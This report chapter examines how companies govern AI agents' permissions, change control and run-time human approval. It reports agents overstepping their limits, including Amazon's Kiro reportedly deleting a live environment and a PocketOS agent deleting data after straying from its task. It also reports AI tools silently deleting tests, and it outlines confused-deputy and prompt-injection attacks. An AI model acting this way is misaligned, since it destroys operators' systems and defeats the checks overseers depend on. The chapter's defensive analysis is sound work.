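For example, an operator who looks after the retailer's cloud systems might have 40 permitted actions. The nightly sales report fails, and the operator asks an agent to find out why and run it again. The task needs three actions: reading the job's log, reading its settings and restarting it. The company has approved the agent for 12 actions. The operator is also permitted nine of these. The other three, such as reading the payroll job's log, are included because the payroll team uses the same agent.

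| Arrangement | Permitted set | Actions available | Not needed for the task | Beyond the operator's own rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed rights | U | 40 | 37 | 0 |
| Its own account | A | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Delegation | U ∩ A | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Delegation for this task only | U ∩ A ∩ T | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last row adds the set T, the three actions that this task needs.

Much of the appeal of borrowed permissions is that they need no setup. But the 37 spare actions may include deleting the environment, and the log records everything the agent does under the operator's name. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, South (2025) warns that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users', so nobody can be held properly to account. South wants agents to act "on behalf of" a user while keeping their own identity visible.

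When an agent has its own account, its actions are logged separately and the company can disable it without affecting anyone else. Koch and Wellbrock treat a separate account as a minimum for production, and rule out both shared service accounts and permanent use of a person's identity. The weakness of a separate account shows in the three actions in the right-hand column.

Delegation removes those three. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives the rule behind the intersection, which is that a system must check every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited, as they stand at the time of the request. If the operator changes jobs and loses access to the sales systems, the agent loses access from its next call.

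However, the intersection restricts the agent only if A is narrow. If somebody approves the agent for everything an administrator can do, U ∩ A is U, and the agent again has all the user's rights, though with better logging. Limiting each task to T would solve that, but a person or a system has to work out T from a sentence in English. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes CAPMAS, which selects a scope from the meaning of the task and then issues tokens whose scope can only get narrower as one agent passes them to another. The cryptography guarantees that the second agent receives no more permissions than the first had, but not that the first had the right ones, since a model may have chosen them.

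Some agents exist to do things their users are not allowed to do. The retailer's customers cannot issue refunds themselves, so U ∩ A contains no refunds for the support agent. Such an agent needs its own account, and the protection has to come from conditions on A, such as the $200 cap and a check that the order belongs to the requesting customer.

Permissions are harder still to set for agents that serve a group. Suppose a finance manager and an intern share a chat channel with an agent. If the agent uses the manager's permissions, the intern can see figures meant for the manager. If it uses only the permissions that everyone in the channel has, one new member with little access can make it useless to the rest. South reports that no widely used protocol supports shared agents.

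### The confused deputy

The three actions that the operator lacks create an opening for a much older kind of misuse. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a person with low privileges gets to act for them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the condition in set notation. With R as the set of permitted pairs of actor and resource, the problem arises when

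(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R,

and the agent uses its own permission to serve the user. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee may not open the personnel database, but the agent may, for its administrative work. If it runs the query, the employee gets the salaries without stealing a password or breaking into anything. The database receives a valid request from an account that it trusts.

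The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that deletes firewall logs after someone outside the privileged IT group asks it for a clean-up. They also describe a more serious scenario, in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate, because the trusted agent did take those actions.

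Delegation blocks the salary request because the query is not in U. It protects much less against hostile text. In prompt injection, an email or web page contains instructions aimed at the model. Surapani and colleagues classify this as a variant of the confused deputy. The text has no authority, but the agent follows it using the authority of the person it is working for. If that person is the head of personnel, the salary query lies within U ∩ A and the database will answer it. A narrow T would help, as would the checks on an agent's earlier steps that Kaptein and colleagues propose.

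### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent's use of borrowed permissions had led to an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that in mid-December 2025 engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. The agent decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours.

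The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, citing the report, that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require for such changes. Employees also described a second incident, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

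In a rebuttal published on 20 February, Amazon said the event had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It said computing, storage and databases had kept working, and no customer had enquired about the interruption. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

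The two accounts conflict less than the tone of Amazon's rebuttal suggests. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that the company neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The two sides nearly agree on the permissions. The newspaper's sources say the agent had the operator's rights, and Amazon says those rights were too broad.

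Both accounts have weaknesses. The newspaper relied on anonymous employees, and Amazon has a commercial reason to blame the role because it sells Kiro. Amazon's internal review of the outage would presumably settle most of the open points, but according to The Stack, only about one of the company's reviews a year becomes public in full.

### If the role was too broad, does it matter that an AI used it?

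Amazon's position is persuasive. A role with narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion whether an agent or an engineer attempted it, and review by a second person works for both. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nothing should have that much access to production without peer review.

A role determines which actions its holder can take, but how often each one happens depends on the holder. If p(a) is the chance that the holder wrongly attempts action a during a task, and c(a) is the resulting loss, the expected loss per task is the sum of p(a) × c(a) over every action the role permits. Giving the role to an agent changes p(a) for every action in this sum, whereas misconfiguring the role adds more actions to it.

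Suppose wrongly deleting an environment costs $500,000. If an engineer attempts it once in 100,000 tasks, the expected loss is $5 a task. If an agent with the same permissions attempts it once in 5,000, the expected loss is $100 a task. These rates are invented, and a good agent might do better than a tired engineer. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statements gave no error rates for work done with or without them. Fortune (2026) reports that the argument resumed with Amazon's outages in March 2026.

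The missing second approval may matter more. If the Financial Times is right that AWS normally required one, then a control on changes made by people did not cover changes made through the agent, and using an AI made a difference for a reason unrelated to the model's judgement. Amazon's new rule is consistent with this. The Stack asks who counts as a "peer" under the rule, and whether it applies to an agent's access as well as a person's.

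Amazon's "user error" rebuttal also does not identify who was responsible for the role. If the role was broader than expected, somebody had set it up that way before the engineer used it, and no review had caught the discrepancy.

An agent that borrows its operator's permissions inherits every error in the operator's role, so a bad role and an unpredictable agent aren't really rival explanations for a wrongful deletion. Giving the agent a separate scope gives the company a second chance to exclude the deletion. If one role in ten wrongly permits it and, independently, so does one agent scope in ten, then delegation, which requires both to permit it, lets it through in one case in a hundred. The benefit disappears if whoever writes the agent's scope copies it from the operator's role.

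### Who should hold ownership

The product team, which builds or runs the agent, knows best what the agent needs and can remove a permission the same day it removes a feature. But the team also has a release date to meet, and if it alone owns the permissions, it approves its own requests. In the retailer's case, the support team could raise its agent's refund limit on a busy afternoon.

An identity or security team already manages staff accounts, and it can revoke a credential at any hour without asking whether this will delay a launch. But it usually cannot judge whether a support agent still needs customers' delivery addresses, so it tends either to approve requests it does not understand or to hold them until somebody explains. Long queues encourage staff to run shadow agents, which nobody has approved.

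A central platform team can build the register and the token service once for everybody, as Sure recommends. According to Microsoft's guidance, central ownership improves consistency but requires clear decision rights. Without the authority to remove an agent's excess access, the platform team can only record it. Centralisation also means that a bad default on the platform reaches every agent in the company.

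The fourth arrangement pairs a business owner with a technical one. Koch and Wellbrock include both in their minimum for small companies, and Microsoft builds both into Entra, where the business owner is called the sponsor and the technical one the owner. The sponsor decides whether the agent should exist, requests access for it and gives the business reason. The owner manages its credentials and configuration, which the sponsor cannot change. Either can disable the agent during an incident. Microsoft says that without these people, nobody is accountable when an agent accumulates excessive permissions or somebody needs to suspend it.

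Dividing responsibility between a technical owner and a sponsor may not work in practice. In Microsoft Entra, the technical owner is optional, and an employee who creates an agent without naming a sponsor normally becomes its sponsor. That employee can then be the only person attached to the agent. Even when two people hold the roles, each may assume that the other is reviewing the permissions.

The pair is still the best starting point, because deciding whether an agent is needed takes different knowledge from deciding how to configure it. Alongside the pair, the team that runs each system should set the limit on what any agent may do there, the platform team should keep the register, and the security team should be able to revoke access without the sponsor's consent. In a firm of twenty people, two employees may split all of these roles, but at least whoever requests a permission should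 not also approve it.

### Microsoft's own agents

Microsoft has published more than most companies about how it manages agents' permissions internally. Its Entra directory gives agents identities separate from those of employees and creates these identities from templates called blueprints. Microsoft documents how an administrator can use a blueprint's page to list every agent made from it, revoke the blueprint's permissions and read logs of administrative changes. Three groups share the work inside the company: AI administrators, agent identity administrators, and the security, compliance and governance teams.

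According to Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, simple agents that only read and present data stay tied to their creator's identity and access, and need no review. Custom agents for the company's catalogue need security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI reviews. When an employee leaves, Microsoft deletes the agents that the employee personally owned. It keeps team-owned agents, but the teams must periodically confirm that they are still accountable for them. Professional developers register each new agent and have 14 days to meet the company's policies. In Microsoft's experience, agents mostly fall out of compliance later, when the policies change.

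Microsoft has hundreds of thousands of agents, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026), which is too many to review by hand. Its register, part of Agent 365, automatically records each agent's owner, status and intended users, and flags agents that are ownerless, unused or duplicated. Automated rules then select the agents that deserve attention based on their permissions, connections and use. One new agent, Cowork, became the company's most widely used within weeks and had 58,000 active users, so an annual review would have come too late.

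Microsoft sells Agent 365 for $15 per user per month, so its account of its own success is partly advertising. Redmond Channel Partner doesn't report how many ownerless agents Microsoft found, or any harm that finding them prevented. Microsoft concedes its operating model is unfinished. The hardest part was establishing a weekly routine in which the IT, security, identity, product and business teams looked at the same information and acted on it together, according to Garima Tiwari, who manages the internal rollout and had expected the technology to be harder.

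## Controlling changes to agents and changes made by agents

Whoever approves an agent's permissions judges how it behaves that day. A month later it may run on a newer model, follow a longer prompt and read different documents, while the register still shows the old approval. Companies also use agents to change program code, cloud settings and customer records. Change control is the procedure by which a company proposes, tests, approves, releases and, if needed, reverses a change to a live system. It has to cover both changes to agents and changes made by them. A change to an agent can affect every task it does afterwards. When an agent changes another system, that system may have its own owner and release procedure.

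### What can alter an agent's behaviour

Companies built most of their change reviews around the release of new code, but an agent's behaviour can change without a release, as the retailer's support agent shows.

| What changes | Example | Who can change it | Can it skip a code release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor puts a newer model behind the same name | The vendor or the agent team | Yes, if the agent calls the model by a general name |
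| System prompt | Somebody deletes the sentence about damaged goods | The agent team | Yes, if the prompt sits in a settings page |
| Tools | A supplier adds a function to its order-lookup tool | The agent team or the supplier | Yes, if the agent fetches its tool list from a remote server |
| Data sources | Last year's returns policy stays on the internal wiki | Anyone who can edit the wiki, or forgets to | Yes |
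| Memory | The agent stores a customer's claim that managers waive the limit | The agent, prompted by its users | Yes |
| Permissions | An administrator widens the agent's payment role | The team that runs the payment system | Yes |

The vendor's update is the hardest of these to notice. Vendors commonly offer a model under a dated name, which refers to one version, and a general name, which they can switch to a newer version. A deployer that uses the general name can therefore get a different model with no entry in its own change log. Using the dated name prevents this until the vendor retires that version. Vendors of agent products also change the guardrails. In 2026, Cursor and Anthropic introduced new default modes that changed when an agent stops to ask for approval.

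A deployer can control many changes to an agent by keeping the model's dated name, the prompt, the tool list and the requested permissions in one file, and by letting the agent run only from a released version of that file. It cannot freeze a wiki or a vendor's servers in the same way, but it can run a fixed set of test tasks against the live agent every day. If the results shift and nobody has recorded a change, somebody should find out why.

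### Singapore's procedure for reviewing changes

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore regulator, added change management to version 1.5 of its guidance for companies after feedback from more than 60 firms. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends change management because small modifications can cascade into larger effects as a system of agents becomes more complex.

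IMDA advises companies to decide in advance which events start a review. It suggests four kinds of trigger:

- technical, such as a model update or a modified tool
- environmental, such as a shift in the business the agent serves
- performance, such as anomalous behaviour or worsening results
- regulatory, when compliance requirements change.

Only the technical triggers depend on someone changing the agent. If the retailer starts selling gift cards, which have different refund rules, the agent's job changes, so it needs another review even if the agent and its prompt stay the same. The performance trigger can catch an unannounced vendor update if someone is measuring performance.

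IMDA sorts changes by risk. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, may get a lighter review. Material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full governance review. Critical changes, which affect high-stakes decisions, may require an immediate new risk assessment.

Treating every "prompt refinement" as a minor change is dangerous. Shang and colleagues found that an agent breaks its company's rules far more often when the prompt leaves them out. Cutting the policy to shorten the prompt would count as a refinement, but it would have a larger effect than many model upgrades.

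Another part of IMDA's guidance offers a better way to grade changes. It separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself). A prompt edit that changes the agent's greeting affects neither. An edit that stops it from consulting a clerk about claims over $100 increases its autonomy, so it belongs in the material tier even if it is only one sentence long. Even the change to the greeting should go through the automatic tests, since nobody can be sure how a model will respond to a new sentence.

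IMDA's procedure is less than a page long. It sets no thresholds and does not specify who chooses the tier, so each company has to decide both.

### One model upgrade, from proposal to rollback

Suppose the vendor releases a newer model and the retailer's support team wants its refund agent to use it. The payment service still rejects any refund above $200.

The release system assigns each change a risk tier based on which parts of the agent's file changed. A new model name makes the change material. If the team could pick the tier, it might relabel its launches to avoid review, as Google's developers did.

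The retailer then runs its test suite of 300 refund requests, including the one for the $900 television, against a staging copy of the payment service. IMDA recommends testing whether the agent completes the task, follows policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and copes with errors and unusual cases. A program can check the order numbers and amounts in the tool calls, but a person or another model has to judge whether the agent explained a refusal properly.

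Two Singaporean tests suggest cases to include. In the first, the consultancy Knovel Engineering checked whether an internal agent at City Developments, a property company, would leak data across departments. It logged in through seven user accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about four business areas, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. The retailer could use the same method to see whether one customer can extract another's orders. In the second, Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent that fills in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need, which a test that checked only whether the form was complete would have missed. The logs of its reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had been given.

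A second reviewer, from the payments team, then reads the proposed change, the test results, including failures, and the plan for reversing the release. This reviewer's approval applies to that version of the agent and does not cover the individual refunds it later issues.

The retailer releases the new version to 5% of customers. It divides them by customer rather than by request, so that someone who is refused cannot reach the other version by trying again. For internal tools, a company can limit the release in other ways, and IMDA suggests starting with experienced users, vetted tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, applied all three limits to coding agents from October 2025. At first, only its own staff could use them, on systems that were not critical and without connections to MCP servers. During that phase, GovTech built central logging and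 a route to approved servers. It then began extending these to other agencies, with contractors to follow. It also removed some controls that were too cumbersome, such as complex local containers.

During the release, the retailer monitors the share of requests that end in a refund, the average refund amount, complaints, and the number of cases passed to clerks. It also counts the requests that the payment service rejects for exceeding the cap. A jump in that number means the new model is requesting refunds it should not, and the retailer learns this without losing any money. IMDA recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each kind of alert, from scheduling a review to halting the agent until a person has investigated.

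If the numbers worsen, the payments team's on-call engineer can restore the old version without waiting for the support team to agree. The engineer has to restore the whole file, because the old model may behave differently with the new prompt. The team should rehearse the rollback beforehand and check that the vendor still offers the old model. Some effects remain after a rollback. The new version may have written notes into the agent's memory that the old version will read, and customers keep the refunds already paid. The retailer therefore needs to log which version issued each refund, so it can find and correct the wrong ones.

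### What a passed test shows

An agent can respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it is reliable. An agent that mishandles a request one time in five still has an 80% chance of passing a single test of that request.

Let p be the agent's failure rate on requests like those in the suite. If the runs are independent, the chance that it passes all of n runs is

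(1 − p)ⁿ.

A common standard rules out any p for which this chance is below 5%, which means any p above roughly 3/n. With 300 clean runs, the retailer can rule out a failure rate above about 1%. Its sixty copies handle 600 refund requests an hour, so they could still make almost six wrong decisions an hour. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

Those runs should combine variety with repetition. In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, the small model succeeded in 29.6% of trials and completed 8% of tasks correctly in all five trials. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been only about 0.2% (0.296⁵), so the model must have been fairly reliable at some tasks and very poor at others. Repeating a scenario shows how reliably the model handles it. But repetition won't expose a weakness in a scenario that the suite leaves out, which is why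 IMDA asks for varied data, repeated runs and small changes to the wording.

The limited release has the same statistical problem. At 5% of traffic, the new version handles 30 requests an hour, or 300 in a ten-hour day. If it gets 1% of them wrong, there is a 95% chance of at least one error that day. If it gets 0.1% wrong, the chance is only 26%, and somebody still has to notice the error. A one-day trial at 5% is likely to reveal common faults but miss rare ones, so a retailer worried about rare, expensive errors should extend the trial or cap the loss.

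The cap itself needs far less testing. The payment service compares two numbers, so if it rejects a $201 refund today, it will reject one tomorrow unless someone changes the service or its settings. When a company moves a rule from the prompt into a system like this, it no longer has to test that rule statistically.

### Changes that agents make to other systems

A coding agent usually proposes a change, which then goes through the company's existing tests, review and staged release. An agent with a live credential can also change production directly and skip some or all of those steps, as happened at PocketOS and, reportedly, in the Kiro outage. For code and cloud settings, the fairly simple remedy is to give the agent a token that only lets it propose changes, and to allow only the release system to apply them.

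When a support agent updates hundreds of customer records an hour, the company can't run a release for every corrected address. It has to apply the release procedure to the agent itself, and then rely on narrow permissions, volume limits and a way to undo each edit.

Changes that people make on an agent's advice are easy to overlook. One such change contributed to a series of failures at Amazon.

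### Amazon's outages of March 2026

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's retail site showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout. On 5 March, an outage of about six hours kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices and account details. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported losses at about 120,000 orders in the first incident and 6.3 million in the second.

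Reports that AI was a factor in Amazon's outages rest on internal documents. *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by Ars Technica, describes a briefing note for a meeting of engineers that cited a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing note, and the later one no longer included the reference to AI, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's underlying systems, acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

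Internal documents also describe a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers changing these systems reportedly had to get additional approvals, document each change in an internal tool and pass automated reliability checks.

Amazon gives a different account in its public statement. It says the meeting was a routine weekly one and the outages reviewed there were unrelated. According to Amazon, none of them involved AI-written code, and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the incident to user error and says its systems allowed the error to have "broader impact than it should have". It denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and says AWS was not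 involved.

Amazon does not identify the outage in which the engineer used the tool, so these accounts give no basis for blaming AI for the 6.3 million lost orders. The reference may have been deleted because the evidence ruled out a suspected cause, or because managers found a real cause embarrassing.

The reported reset and Amazon's denial are compatible. As described, the reset applied to changes to critical systems whether a person or an AI wrote them, so it was not a rule specifically for AI users. Amazon's statement does not mention the reset.

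A company-wide rule for AI-written code would not have helped in the incident Amazon describes, because a person made the change. The fault lay in a data source, which can make an agent's behaviour go wrong without any release. A review based on how critical the target system is would at least have covered the engineer's change. A staged release might have limited the damage even if the reviewer had also trusted the wiki.

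### What DORA found about speed and stability

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, has studied software teams for more than a decade. It measures two things relevant to change control, throughput and instability. Throughput is how quickly and how often changes reach production. Instability is how often a release needs immediate repair and how much unplanned work incidents cause.

In 2024 DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) instead found higher throughput among people who used AI more, but instability was still higher too. DORA suggests that teams had adapted for speed before their surrounding systems could handle it safely.

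The 2025 findings come from a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals that June and July, and DORA used 78 interviews to help interpret the results. It scored each respondent's AI adoption by how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it to solve a problem. It then estimated how outcomes differ between people with the same traits, environment and processes but different adoption scores.

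That design has limits, because respondents reported their own teams' performance at a single point in time. DORA adjusts for other causes it has measured, but pressure to ship could lead a company both to push AI on its staff and to break more releases, and a survey cannot fully separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of AI. The score also measures a person's habits with any kind of AI, so it does not isolate agents, let alone agents with access to production. DORA belongs to a company that sells AI tools, though the instability result is unlikely to help sell them.

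DORA found no evidence that instability did less harm where AI adoption was higher. Unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout. These findings don't support some engineers' argument that instability is acceptable because a team that ships faster can also repair faster.

Google Cloud draws the stronger conclusion from the research that more changes lead to instability when teams lack strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. This is plausible and fits older DORA work on what makes releases safe. But DORA says its survey is poorly suited to explaining why throughput improved between the two years and instability did not.

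DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) builds on the 2025 research. In it, DORA warns of a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking generated code, and says testing and change approval must scale with the volume of code. DORA also puts financial figures on the gains and losses, which it calls a "high-uncertainty estimate meant to spark a conversation" (InfoQ, 2026).

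More recent data suggest that part of the problem is easing. CircleCI, which sells software for testing and releasing code, analysed 22 million automated workflows from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), reports that success rates on the main branch, the shared version of the code that teams release from, had recovered from a five-year low and that teams were repairing broken main branches sooner. These figures show whether changes passed the companies' own checks, so they are weak evidence of how often changes failed for customers.

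### When review becomes the bottleneck

Releasing more changes causes more failures, even if the failure rate stays the same. If a company releases 100 changes a week and 2% of them fail, it has two failures a week. If agents help it release 300 and the rate stays at 2%, it has six. To keep customers from experiencing more failures than before, the company must cut the rate by two-thirds, to about 0.67%.

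More review is the obvious way to achieve that, but it may require more reviewers than a company has. If each change takes half an hour to review, 100 changes a week need 50 hours of review and 300 need 150. Without enough reviewers, either the queue grows or the reviewers skim.

The best evidence for this objection comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI at different times, so the study could compare changes at a firm after adoption with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted, which is a stronger design than a single survey. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but code review kept the full gain from reaching software output. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

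In survey research by the software company JetBrains, teams using AI also said that the volume of generated changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess, according to *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026). CircleCI's data also show a queue. Daily activity on feature branches, where developers keep unfinished work, had grown by 40% since the first quarter of 2026, against 17% on the main branch.

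Confident Commit explains the cost with Little's law, a result from operations research:

average time to finish = average work in progress ÷ average completion rate.

A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week takes two weeks, on average, to finish each one. If agents raise the number in progress to 40 but the team still finishes 10 a week, each change takes four weeks. A security fix stuck in that queue leaves the company exposed for twice as long, so a review step that delays changes can itself create risk.

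The usual response is to automate routine checks and have people review the changes that matter. Suppose the company sorts its 300 changes into tiers. Thirty affect payments or customer data, and two people spend 45 minutes each reviewing every one. Another 90 each get a 20-minute review by one person. The remaining 180, such as text corrections and routine updates, are released if they pass automated tests. Review takes 45 + 30 = 75 hours in total, which is half the time needed to review everything but 50% more than the company spent before.

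Staged release reduces the harm from the failures that get through. If a failure that reaches every customer counts as one unit of harm, one that the company catches while only 5% of customers have the change counts as 0.05. The original two failures, released to everybody at once, caused 2 units of harm. If the company now has six failures but catches four of them at the 5% stage, the total is 4 × 0.05 + 2 = 2.2 units, so three times as many failures cause only 10% more harm. Spotify seems to be taking a similar approach. After AI-assisted development more than doubled its monthly merged changes, it changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

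These controls depend on correct tests and tiers, and agents can undermine both. Gene Kim, a software researcher who wrote the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, describes AI tools silently deleting tests. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can also build the same misunderstanding into both, so the change will pass. The tests and release rules that guard critical systems therefore need an owner outside the team using the agent, and the agent's token should not grant permission to edit them.

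A change that looks harmless can also be sorted into the wrong tier. The engineer at Amazon presumably did not expect the change to spread as far as it did. A company can check its sorting by having people review a random sample of lowest-tier changes after release. Reviewing nine of the 180 changes, at half an hour each, adds four and a half hours of work a week. If reviewers keep finding changes that affect payments or customer data, the company should tighten the sorting rule before letting agents send more work through that tier.

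## Human approval of an agent's actions

Under run-time approval, a person judges individual actions as the agent works, rather than a version of the agent before release. The software around the model pauses before running a tool call, shows the call to an approver, and runs or cancels it depending on the answer. In principle, this step can catch anything the other controls miss, but its effectiveness depends on how well the approver judges the call.

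### From request to answer

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval. IMDA suggests four triggers for approval: high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, irreversible actions such as payments, unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's job, and actions that cross limits set by users.

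Software usually applies such triggers as an ordered list of rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate in which deny rules come first and block an action even if other rules allow it. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, reads files without asking for approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a terminal command can be permanent. Because a permanent permission also covers later uses of the command, CodeBuddy can ask again when a familiar command arrives with a suspicious addition.

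IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and to make the risk clear. Many prompts show only the command, which may reveal little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action. Some actions look harmless until the approver knows what came before them, so an interface in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) links the request to the relevant earlier steps and shows their combined effect.

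If the agent writes the explanation that an approver reads, it will repeat its mistakes there. If the PocketOS agent did assume that its deletion would affect only staging, it would have told an approver the same. The service that holds the data should therefore supply the key facts, such as which environment a volume belongs to and when it was last backed up.

A request also needs a deadline. Suppose the retailer's agent asks a clerk to approve the $900 television refund. The clerk sees the order, the amount and the customer's messages, and has 30 minutes to answer. Approval covers a single refund of that amount on that order. If nobody answers in time, the payment service rejects the refund and the agent tells the customer that a clerk will reply the next day. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable. Anthropic's auto mode escalates to a person after its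 classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the run if no user is present.

Denying an agent approval partway through a task can do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had never started, so the agent should request approval before the first step that is hard to reverse.

### Approving actions, approving plans and watching

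A person can approve each action, approve a plan before the agent begins, or watch the agent and stop it if something goes wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the approver of each decision "in the loop" and the watcher "on the loop". Someone "over the loop" only sets objectives and reviews overall results, which takes little time per agent but means they discover harm to individuals late.

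Approving a plan takes one decision, while approving each step might take dozens, and people seem to engage more with plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. However, an agent may abandon its plan when it meets an obstacle, much as the PocketOS agent left its routine task after a credential mismatch. Approving a plan restricts the agent only if another system turns the plan into permissions.

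Watching an agent works when its actions are slow enough to stop. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to rely on watching. Even so, developers move towards watching as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and the share rises with use, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026). Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted in The Greek Courier (2026). Anthropic interprets the change as growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may just be replacing a default they never wanted.

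Agents in other business processes have usually had less freedom to act on their own. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The paper focused on 86 respondents whose agents were in production or on trial, 60 of whom reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened. Of those 60, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. One agent recommended repairs to live systems, and engineers carried them out.

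Some of the interventions counted in this survey may be a person reading a finished answer rather than approving an action. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. Control appears much looser in newer figures from Claude Code. Anthropic found that by mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some terminal commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. But those figures describe developers using one product, so they don't show that agents at banks or insurers now run longer unattended.

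### How carefully people check

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. A high rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because a careful user would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were safe. It does not prove trust either, and *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver.

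To measure attention directly, researchers have to know which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six that auto mode's classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

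Anthropic published this result to justify replacing the prompts, and its testers were not working on their own code, which may matter a good deal. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount contrary evidence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for it came from paid online workers judging matters in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic tasks. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public abandoned their own answer for wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for West Point cadets.

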